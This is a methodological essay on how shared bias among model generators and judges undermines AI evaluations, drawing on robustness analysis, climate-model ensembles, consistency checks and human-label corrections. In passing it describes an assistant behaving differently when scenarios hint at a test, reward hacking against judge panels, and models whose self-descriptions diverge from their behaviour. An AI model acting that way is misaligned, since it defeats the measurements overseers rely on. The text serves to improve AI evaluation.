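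Levins tried to make sure that the models supporting a claim were independent of one another. One of his examples is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. Two quite different models supported it, but both assumed that evolution moves toward the best possible population, and both ignored genetics. He therefore added a third model with explicit genes.

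He also gave an example of agreement that meant little. Two models imply that species capable of faster growth have smaller average populations. But in both models, the number that represents fast growth also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result. The models agreed partly because they shared this unintended effect, much as scenarios from one generator might all contain a memo.

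Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that this kind of agreement isn't empirical evidence. Lehtinen explains their objection in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* by noting that deriving a result from another model doesn't change how well the result fits any observation. A result that follows from all the models must be true if at least one of them is true, but scientists rarely know that one is. If every model is false, the shared result can be false too.

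Weisberg, in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), and others reply that agreement between models supports a more modest claim, that if their common core holds, the result will usually follow. Whether the core holds in nature is a separate question that needs data. Levins may not have disagreed, since according to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, he wasn't proposing a method to guarantee the truth of results.

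Lehtinen illustrates the conditional claim with a model of predators and prey. In the original version, a poison that kills both species in proportion to their numbers leaves more prey and fewer predators. This version assumes that the prey can't hide, but later modelers got the same result with prey that can. This gave more reason to think that the result comes from how the two species affect each other's growth, which both versions share.

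In 2025, McLoone, Orzack and Sober replied that a mathematical derivation is a logical truth, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from it. Lehtinen answers that real scientists aren't perfect reasoners and do learn which assumptions a result depends on. That seems right, but he also accepts that scientists learn almost nothing if they vary only assumptions they already expected to be irrelevant.

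If an evaluator finds the same score in hospital and warehouse contexts, she has some reason to think that it comes from something the contexts have in common. They share the assistant, but also the generator and the judge, and she can't tell from the agreement which of them is responsible.

Unlike Levins's models, her scenarios produce empirical evidence, because each run is a new observation of the assistant. The objection that nothing new has been observed therefore doesn't apply, but the problem of the shared source remains.

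### Twenty-four climate models

Climate research centers often borrow each other's code or build models in similar ways. Scientists can measure how much these models have in common because they have weather records to compare them with. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared the climate of 1979 to 1999, as simulated by 24 models, with observations of 35 quantities, including rainfall and temperature, and mapped each model's errors. The models were from the generation used for the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

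The maps of winter rainfall errors were very similar. Each model's errors correlated with the average error of all 24 models, with correlations ranging from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical. Pennell and Reichler calculated the effective number of models using a formula that gives 1 if all the errors are identical and 24 if they are uncorrelated. The result was about 7.5 when they first subtracted the average error, but between three and four when they left it in.

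The lower figure is the relevant one here because most of a shared bias would be in the average error. Their other method gave about nine whether or not they removed the average error first, because its calculation of correlations subtracts the average anyway. The same cancellation hides b from the evaluator.

Even three or four may be too high for estimating the uncertainty of an average, because Pennell and Reichler's formula measures the number of distinct error patterns, not how much averaging reduces the error. If every pair of models had an error correlation of 0.5, their formula would give 3.6, while the formula for effective sample size used earlier would give 1.9.

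Shared code explains only part of the similarity. Nine pairs of models were especially similar, and the models in each pair came from the same center or shared code. But removing six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%. These figures are for an old generation of models and for errors in simulating the recent past. Models with similar errors about the past won't necessarily make similar errors about future warming.

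Waiting for new models doesn't guarantee an independent test either. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) considers testing relationships found in one generation of climate models against the next. If modeling centers have kept much of their code, the test is not fully independent. But many centers were rewriting the parts that simulate clouds, so the new generation was a better test of results that depend on clouds. A test's independence therefore depends on whether the part that might be wrong has changed, not on how much of the model is new.

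### When is passing a check evidence?

Passing a check is evidence against a bias if the bias would probably have made the result fail. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that cues such as the memo distort her results. She changes the industry, and the score stays the same. If that change leaves the cues in place, the result had the same chance of passing, perhaps 95%, whether or not the cues distort it. Her estimate should therefore stay at 50%, however many industries she tries.

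Now suppose a person who has studied real workplaces rewrites the scenarios to remove any cues that suggest a test. If the cues do distort the results, she expects this check to reveal the distortion 80% of the time, so the result would pass only 20% of the time. If they don't, it would pass 95% of the time. A pass now multiplies the odds of distortion by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and lowers its probability from 50% to about 17%.

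The 80% is a judgment about the check, and she should be able to defend it. She needs a reason to think the rewriting removed the cues, which is harder to find if the generator did the rewriting, since it may have put them back. She needs enough scenarios to notice a shift of the size that worries her. She also needs to know that the rewriting didn't make the situations more or less tempting, since a real change in behavior could cancel out a change in bias. She could support the 80% by planting a known cue in some scenarios and seeing whether the check detects it, although a planted cue may be easier to find than a natural one.

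Her conclusion also applies only to the cues. The same judge scored the old and new scenarios, so if it is too lenient about flattery in both, the rewritten scenarios will pass the invariance check and the average will still be too low.

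## How much shared error do consistency checks find in practice?

Consistency checks catch errors that make a judge contradict itself, such as a tendency to agree with any statement, but they may miss a mistaken idea of honesty that the judge applies consistently. Their value therefore depends on which kind of error real models make. Researchers first studied this in single models and have recently measured it in pairs of models that make the same mistake.

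### Errors without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines how to test models on questions that nobody can answer with certainty. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues started with chess, where programs have long been better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so even a beginner could tell that the rating should stay the same. When the researchers rotated or reflected 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

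GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Prompting it to consider both versions together reduced this to 2.9%, but made its answers to paraphrased questions slightly less consistent. Fluri and colleagues warned that a model can pass such checks and still be wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) examines whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. One of its measures of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election and will trade at those prices, the trader can sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, collect $1.20 in total and pay out at most $1.

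Overall inconsistency across ten kinds of check had a correlation of between 0.49 and 0.85 with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Individual checks were less dependable. Inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites, but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

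Making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score, which measures accuracy. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks.

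*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows how removing a contradiction can make a forecast worse. In its example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the 40% was right, the change makes that forecast less accurate. The paper also tests two methods that removed every contradiction from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Making the smallest possible adjustment improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts made it 4.0% worse.

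A model trained for the task improved the score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency. The improvement was only 2.7% when the model wasn't given the reasoning behind each forecast. Its training also used the real outcomes of past questions, which are an *external anchor*, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the model. The result therefore doesn't show that consistency alone can correct a shared error.

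### When two models accept the same false claim

An evaluator who uses one model to check another needs to know how often both will make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it *false agreement* when two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is now the correlation between the two models' errors on those claims, the rate of false agreement is

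FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models will accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, at a correlation of about 0.69, when the better model errs only where the other one does.

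Calculating this rate requires an answer key that shows which claims are false. To learn about the rate without one, Gorbett and colleagues use *complement pairs*, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, even if the person checking doesn't know which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The rate of false agreement can't be lower than the share of pairs on which this happens, so that share is called the *consistency floor*.

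A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is called a flip. If both models flip on the same pair, it is a *shared flip*, and their answers are consistent but all wrong.

In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 complement pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is therefore 6%, while the rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, the models don't both contradict themselves, so an evaluator without an answer key can't tell these errors from correct answers.

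One model may accept two contradictory claims while the other accepts only one of them. The evaluator can see that the first model contradicted itself, but she can't tell whether the claim both models accepted is the true one.

### Why more unlabeled data doesn't help

Suppose two models both accept claim A and reject its complement, claim B. Both models are right if A is true, and both are wrong, a shared flip, if A is false. Their answers are the same in either case, so no statistic calculated from the answers alone can distinguish the two cases. Collecting more pairs would only measure more precisely how often the models answer this way.

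The evaluator can still limit the possible number of false agreements. If both models accept the same claim on 80 of the 100 pairs, between 6 and 80 of those agreements must be false. Gorbett and colleagues proved that no narrower range is possible without further assumptions, because each extreme would occur if a certain set of the claims were true.

A common assumption is that models' errors are independent once the true answer is known. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, uses this assumption to estimate error rates from patterns of agreement. But when models share errors, the method can count their agreement as evidence that they are right. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On models' answers about movie reviews, the actual rate of false agreement exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

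### How much the floor finds

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They calculated the floor on four datasets: simple facts, yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), questions about whether one text implies another (RTE), and movie reviews (IMDB). They also used a fifth dataset, a collection of common misconceptions called TruthfulQA, but did not calculate the floor on it because it had no suitable complements.

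They measured each model's judgment in two ways. One was its text output, measured as the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true. The other was a probe of its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the claim. Unlike the unsupervised probes described earlier, these probes were trained on claims labeled true or false. A *mass-mean* probe finds the direction from the average activation for false claims to the average for true ones, and a *logistic* probe fits the weights that best separate true claims from false ones.

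The outputs tended toward yes, which makes the floor look more effective than it is. A model that accepted every claim would accept both claims in every pair, so the floor would detect all its false agreements. Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by raising the threshold for acceptance until each model's output and probe accepted the same share of claims. The table shows the percentage of false agreements that the floor detected.

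| How the models' judgments were read | Simple facts | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, uncorrected | 98 | 74 | 71 | 85 |
| Output, matched to mass-mean probe | 78 | 33 | 30 | 45 |
| Output, matched to logistic probe | 78 | 36 | 32 | 37 |
| Mass-mean probe, trained on both claims | 77 | 5 | 21 | 34 |
| Mass-mean probe, trained on one claim | 81 | 20 | 46 | 32 |
| Logistic probe, trained on both claims | 48 | 37 | 39 | 37 |
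| Logistic probe, trained on one claim | 98 | 62 | 60 | 59 |

The correction reduced the range for outputs from 71–98% to 30–78%. On the three harder datasets, the floor then missed more than half of the false agreements. Between 17% and 29% were shared flips. In the rest, one model contradicted itself while the other flipped the pair.

The missed errors matter because false agreement was common. For a typical pair of models on those three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models' corrected outputs accepted were false. The floor showed only that at least 2% to 11% were false. It worked best on simple facts, where false agreement was least common, at below 3%.

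### Consistency training can hide errors

Training on both claims in each pair encourages a probe to accept one and reject the other. After this training, the floor detected a smaller share of false agreements in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. These are shares of the errors that remained after training, so the training may have removed some errors as well as hiding others.

In the example of 100 pairs, suppose further training stops the two models from ever accepting both claims in a pair. They now have to choose one claim in each of the six pairs where they used to accept both. The floor falls from 6% to zero whichever claims they keep. But false agreement stays at 10% if they share a misconception and keep the false claim each time, and drops to 4% if they keep the true claim each time. The new answers look equally consistent in both cases, so a lower floor after such training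 isn't evidence of greater accuracy.

Gorbett and colleagues trained probes this way, not whole language models, but an experiment on small language models also suggests that consistency alone doesn't favor truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), half the training data was false. When all the false answers followed one coherent rule, models of every size tested showed no preference for the true ones.

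### More accurate, but not more independent

Reading activations instead of text reduced false agreement. Across all five datasets, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their corrected outputs, and 9.1% when judged by their mass-mean probes. In the formula, the part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes made fewer mistakes, but they were not better independent checks on each other, since their errors had a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the outputs.

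The comparison favors the probes because only they were trained on labeled claims. Both probes in a pair were trained on the same claims, which might have caused some shared errors. Training them on separate claims slightly lowered the correlation for logistic probes but didn't lower it for mass-mean probes, and false agreement didn't change.

Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement, much as with benchmark answers. With mass-mean probes, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The mixed-family pairs also included two less accurate models that were the only ones from their families and so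 could not appear in same-family pairs. Without those two models, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed-family pairs, and the reduction with mass-mean probes was still about one percentage point.

Choosing the two models with the least correlated errors can increase false agreement. On simple facts, that pair falsely agreed on 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. Their errors overlapped less than usual for models of their accuracy, but they made many more errors than the best pair did.

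### Can a detector find the hidden errors?

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false agreements among the claims that both probes accepted. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen false agreement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When they trained and tested the detector on separate claims from the same dataset, it was right 82% of the time with mass-mean probes and 73% with logistic probes.

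Performance fell to 64% and 66% on datasets that the detector wasn't trained on. For some pairs of models, the detector did worse than guessing, so it would have directed a reviewer toward the correct claims. On simple facts, reviewing the most suspicious 10% of claims found 78% of the false agreements when the detector was trained on that dataset, but only 38% when it was trained on the others.

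A simpler method looks for claims that at least one of the two probes only just accepted. It needed no examples of false agreement, and it ranked claims correctly 71% of the time with mass-mean probes and 77% with logistic ones. The proof about shared flips still holds, because the probes were trained on labeled claims, so this method also depends on an external anchor.

A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations, so comparing the two wasn't what made the detector work. Ranking the claims with ordinary truth probes did better still, at 90% when the detector used mass-mean probes. An evaluator with labeled examples should probably use them to train a better judge rather than to look for a special sign of shared error.

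### Does agreement predict correctness?

Evaluators often treat agreement as a measure of confidence, even without complement pairs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers that 53 students on a university course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. For each question, a student collected 50 answers and recorded how many matched the most common one.

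The most common answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on the science questions, with at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, but its answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

The students wrote their own prompts, so the project was also a rough invariance check. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave mostly wrong answers with at least 80% agreement for every student who asked. The range of prompts was small, because each question typically went to only two or three students. A few questions may also have had faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement came from a tendency to avoid option D.

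A smaller test suggested that models from different companies share some of these confident errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on the same 14 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but the excess of matches for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant.

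Agreement has some use. For Sonnet 4.6, its rank correlation with correctness was 0.74. Ding also calculated that stopping once the answers reached a consensus would cut the number of samples by about 60% without increasing the error rate. An evaluator can use agreement to judge when more answers would be redundant, even if the answer she already has is wrong.

### An error common to every judge

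Numerical scores have the same limit as yes-or-no answers. Afrin and Shihab (2026) proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a panel's scores can't reveal an error all its members share, even if the size of the error varies between responses.

An error of this kind can affect some responses more than others, so unlike a constant bias, it doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares them. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal it.

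Errors like this become more serious when someone selects the highest score. If a generator writes 32 responses and keeps the one the panel scores highest, the panel has likely overrated that response. Afrin and Shihab showed that the average overrating, apart from any constant offset, is at most √(2v ln K) for K candidates, where v is the variance of the panel's average error. This holds if large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. If the panel's average error has a standard deviation of one point, the limit is about 1.2 points for two candidates and 2.6 for 32. An evaluator who generates many scenarios and reports the one with the highest deception score has the same problem.

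Using more judges helped a little in a test on 120 mathematics problems. A panel of five judges chose a correct answer from 32 candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. The model that wrote the candidates solved only about 3% of the problems, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

Comparing judges' scores with an external reference could reveal their shared error, but an unreliable reference can also make it seem that there is one. If a reference score is two points too low, even accurate judges will seem two points too generous. Afrin and Shihab proved that two references can correct for this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They then compared two models that could serve as references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they can't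 both have been good measures of quality on the open-ended prompts.

Human ratings have exposed at least one error of this kind. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how models described themselves with how judges rated their behavior. Ratings by language models tended to match the self-descriptions, while human ratings of the same behavior did not. A researcher who used only model judges, even a larger panel of them, could have taken this match as evidence that the self-descriptions were accurate.

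### From fixed claims to generated scenarios

The consistency floor should be easiest to apply to the evaluator's judges. She could give two judges each of her 100 transcripts and ask separately whether they accept "the assistant deceived the user" and "the assistant did not deceive the user". If both judges accept both claims about six transcripts, they share at least six errors. But if both classify flattering omissions as honest, they will reject the first claim and accept the second, and the floor will not include that shared error.

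She would need yes-or-no judgments for this, because a score from 1 to 10 has no natural complement. As before, a flaw in her wording could look like an error by the judges, for example if the claims don't make clear what counts as deception.

The floor can't include errors in the choice of scenarios, such as putting a secret memo in every one. A complement pair tests a claim about a transcript, and leaving out other kinds of scenario doesn't make any such claim false.

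When a model writes the complements, some pairs may be faulty. If both claims in a pair are true, two accurate judges will accept both, and the evaluator will count a shared error that didn't happen. In the example of 100 pairs, six faulty pairs could account for the whole floor. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write opposites for forecasting questions and used another model call to filter out bad ones. They checked 50 of the remaining pairs by hand and found no faults, but that result is compatible with a fault rate of up to 5.8%, nearly the size of the floor in the example.

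Gorbett and colleagues didn't test claims the models had generated themselves, and they suspect that errors may be more correlated on such claims. They also turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it, and always paired two different models. Nobody has measured the floor on shared error for two copies of one model, or for frontier models that judge long transcripts after reasoning about them. More capable models may well contradict themselves less often, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5 in Fluri and colleagues' tests. Their floor could then be close to zero even if they shared many errors.

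## What can measure or reduce the shared bias?

To measure a shared bias, an evaluator needs data from outside the model, such as human answers, expert labels or known outcomes. She doesn't need much, but it has to come from cases similar to the ones she wants to know about.

### How many people is a simulated survey worth?

Suppose a school wants to know what share of its students could answer a new test question. It could ask a model to answer as 1,000 imaginary students, but adding simulated answers narrows the confidence interval around a value that may be wrong. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to choose how many simulated answers to use.

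In their example, 40% of real students would answer correctly, but the model's simulated students do so 60% of the time. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it no longer includes 40%. The school can't detect this error because it doesn't know that the true rate is 40%.

But the school has old questions that real students have answered. For each one, it simulates answers, calculates an interval from the first k of them, and checks whether the interval includes the real students' average. It then picks the largest k for which the intervals miss that average on at most 2.5% of the old questions, at that k and at every smaller one. For the new question, it uses only k simulated answers.

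The goal is a 95% interval, but the limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the real students' average is itself an estimate. When an interval misses the true share, that average is about equally likely to fall on either side of the truth, so the school can count on seeing only about half of the misses. Huang, Wu and Wang also widen every interval, because an interval centered on the wrong value falls short of 95% coverage at any k. In their experiments, they doubled the variance in the formula, then divided k by two to get the number of people the model is equivalent to.

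They compare the model to a call center with a small hidden staff, drawn at random from the population. Every call reaches one of the same people. If there are 23 of them, their average will usually be within 0.2 of the population's, and even a million calls can't improve on that accuracy. This limit resembles the one on effective sample size described earlier, but here the human answers can be used to estimate it.

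Huang, Wu and Wang tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from Pew surveys and 412 school mathematics questions. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o was worth the most, at about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the mathematics questions, every model was worth around 20 people or fewer. The intervals missed about as often as intended, or less often, on questions not used to choose k.

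These values are more useful for comparing models and topics than as literal counts of people. The experiments used a more cautious interval than the school example did. If the answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, this interval's margin at GPT-4o's value of 58 is nearly 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual formula gives the same margin for a sample of about four real people.

### Correcting many scores with a few human labels

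The survey method widens the interval to allow for bias but leaves the estimate where it was. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, which also moves the estimate:

estimate = average judge score on the unlabeled items + average of (human score − judge score) on the labeled items

Suppose a judge model flags 12% of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive. Experts then read another 100 transcripts, chosen at random from the same source, and find deception in 20. The judge flags 12 of those 20 and wrongly flags one honest transcript, for a total of 13. Its rate on the expert-labeled transcripts is therefore 7 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the source is 12% + 7% = 19%.

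| Method | Estimated deception rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 2 |
| Experts alone | 20% | 8 |
| Judge corrected by experts | 19% | 6 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin of error but probably the worst estimate. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one based on 167 expert labels alone.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's scores by an adjustable weight. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. A suitable weight, which is zero for a useless judge, makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

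Human labels can correct a judge's bias even if the evaluator doesn't know its cause. In a demonstration by Arawjo with constructed data, a new prompt improves written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also makes it shorter, and the judge gives longer texts higher scores. As a result, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human labels per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

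Arawjo adapted the correction to nine common significance tests and ran about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to find. The corrected tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, as they should, even when the judge had several biases at once. Without the correction, false positives on short rating scales were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge makes little random error.

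The correction works only if the evaluator picks the items for labeling at random. She also has to keep them separate from any labels she used to improve the judge, or the judge will look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and the human ones. At 0.4, each human label counts for about one and a half labels, while below 0.2 the judge adds almost nothing.

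In the evaluator's case, a more basic limitation is that the experts read transcripts from the same generator. If a secret memo in every scenario makes the assistant behave well, the experts will correctly label the assistant's behavior honest, so the correction removes the judge's bias but not the generator's.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels such methods can save. For yes-or-no scores, no such unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5. Even with unlimited judge scores, 100 labels then give an estimate no more precise than 200 labels would give alone.

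To see why, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge is right about 90% of its answers. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are rejecting correct ones. Even then, half of the answers it rejects are correct. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone.

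In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no scores, the possible gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the gain somewhat, but not beyond a factor of two for the best models. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025), an off-the-shelf judge reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2%, and a judge trained for the task reduced it by up to 24.8%.

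The limit is especially hard to avoid when misconduct is rare. If an assistant is honest in 98% of scenarios, the limit applies even to a judge that is right 97% of the time. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the assistant could at best make each label as useful as four. That accuracy may be realistic where checking is much easier than doing, for example when the judge can use a log file to check whether the assistant deleted a record it claims to have kept.

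### Separating quality from bias without labels

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce shared bias without human labels. Judges' scores can rise and fall together for reasons other than quality. If several judges give long answers higher scores, for example, a majority vote will favor long answers too. CARE analyzes how the scores of 11 to 20 judges vary together and attributes the pattern to a few hidden factors. It treats one factor as quality and the others as shared biases, then weights the judges accordingly.

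CARE did better than the standard ways of combining votes, which had barely helped Kohli's panel. It had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings, and one of its two versions was the most accurate on five of six datasets with yes-or-no or preference judgments. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, but on the same dataset its error was only about 9% below that of a simple average. The choice of version also matters. On one set of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

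To recover the factors, Zhao and colleagues must assume that few judges resemble each other for reasons other than the hidden factors. For numerical ratings, they also assume that the factors are independent and affect the judges in distinct patterns. Even then, the calculation doesn't identify which factor is quality. They normally choose the strongest one, because quality should affect all the judges, while a bias should be weaker or affect only some of them.

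That choice can fail when every judge shares a bias. If all the judges overlook flattering omissions, the factor labeled "quality" will include their mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful, which means the evaluator again relies on an external reference.

An evaluator needs human ratings to decide whether a judge's preference is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested removing a judge's preference for length. On a set of machine-written summaries, longer ones got higher human scores, with a correlation of 0.79, and removing the preference made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

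Human labels can also help an evaluator choose a panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the verdicts of 32 models with the range of human opinion on three sets of language questions. The panel matched that range about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, and they extrapolated that adding similar judges would never raise this above 4.0 labels. But replacing at most two members of a five- or seven-judge panel made its errors 25% to 56% more diverse by their measure and slightly raised accuracy. The replaced judges were among the six most accurate individually but duplicated each other.

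### A crossed design

Replacing the generator, as in the earlier checks, can show that a score depends on which model wrote the scenarios. In a crossed design, every subject gets every generator's scenarios and every judge scores every transcript, so the evaluator can also estimate how much the generator, subject and judge each contribute to differences in scores.

Suppose four models write 25 scenarios each. The evaluator runs three assistants in all 100 scenarios, and four models judge each of the 300 transcripts, which gives 1,200 scores. She adds 25 scenarios written by people who know the workplaces and 25 drawn from real conversations. Experts label a random sample of all the transcripts.

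For one assistant, split the bias common to all the models into c₁, which all the generators share, and c₂, which all the judges share. Let g and j be the parts that differ between generators and between judges. If those parts average zero and are independent, then with G generators, J judges and N scenarios,

expected squared error = (c₁ + c₂)² + Var(g)/G + Var(j)/J + Var(u)/N

| Comparison | What it estimates |
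|---|---|
| Scenarios from one generator, with the same assistant and judge | Context-specific variation, Var(u) |
| Average scores on different generators' scenarios | Differences between generators, Var(g) |
| Different judges' scores for the same transcripts | Differences between judges, Var(j) |
| The gap between two assistants, for each generator and judge | Whether generators or judges treat the assistants differently |
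| Model-written scenarios and those from people or real use | The bias all the generators share, c₁ |
| Model judges' scores and expert labels for the same transcripts | The bias all the judges share, c₂ |

Suppose deception is scored from 0 to 1, and one assistant averages 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.24 on the four generators' scenarios. The variance of these averages is 0.0039. If scores within each set of 25 scenarios have a standard deviation of 0.10, chance differences between scenarios account for 0.01/25 = 0.0004 of that variance. This leaves 0.0035 for Var(g), or a standard deviation of about 0.06. The overall average is 0.17, with a standard error of √(0.0039/4), or 0.031. Treating all 100 scenarios as independent would give a standard error of about 0.011. The 0.031 estimate is still rough because it rests on only four generators, and she would have to add the uncertainty from the judges.

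Suppose the assistant averages 0.30 on the scenarios from real conversations. The gap of 0.13, with its sign reversed, estimates c₁. It is far larger than the differences between generators would explain. Comparing the four models with each other could not have revealed this gap, and adding more generators would reduce only the 0.031.

The gap measures c₁ only if the real conversations are a fair sample of the situations she cares about. If she picked them because something had gone wrong, they would contain more deception. The scenarios written by people help because she can ask the writers to cover the same situations the models did, though the writers may have blind spots of their own.

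*Play Favorites*, the study of self-preference described earlier, comes closest to this design, because every model judged the answers of all nine. But the prompts came from existing datasets, so the study did not cross generators with the other two roles. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra points to other models from their own families. Without human scores, favoritism can be invisible, because if a judge's answers are worse than the rest and it overrates them by just enough, all the answers will appear equally good.

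A fully crossed design is less expensive than it looks, since the extra judge scores cost little compared with expert time. The evaluator can also leave out some combinations if enough overlap remains to compare the models in each role.

### Problems with human anchors

People are slow, expensive and biased too. How much their bias matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she is simulating a survey, she wants to reproduce the respondents' own opinions and mistakes, so the main danger is an unrepresentative sample. But if she wants to know whether an assistant deceived someone, human judgment is only a way to measure this. If all the experts miss the same flattering omission, the corrected estimate will not account for it either.

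Known outcomes, where they exist, are a better check on the judge because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of honesty. A researcher can plant false statements in some transcripts and count how many the judge catches, or use scenarios in which a log records what the assistant actually did. These tests won't cover every kind of deception.

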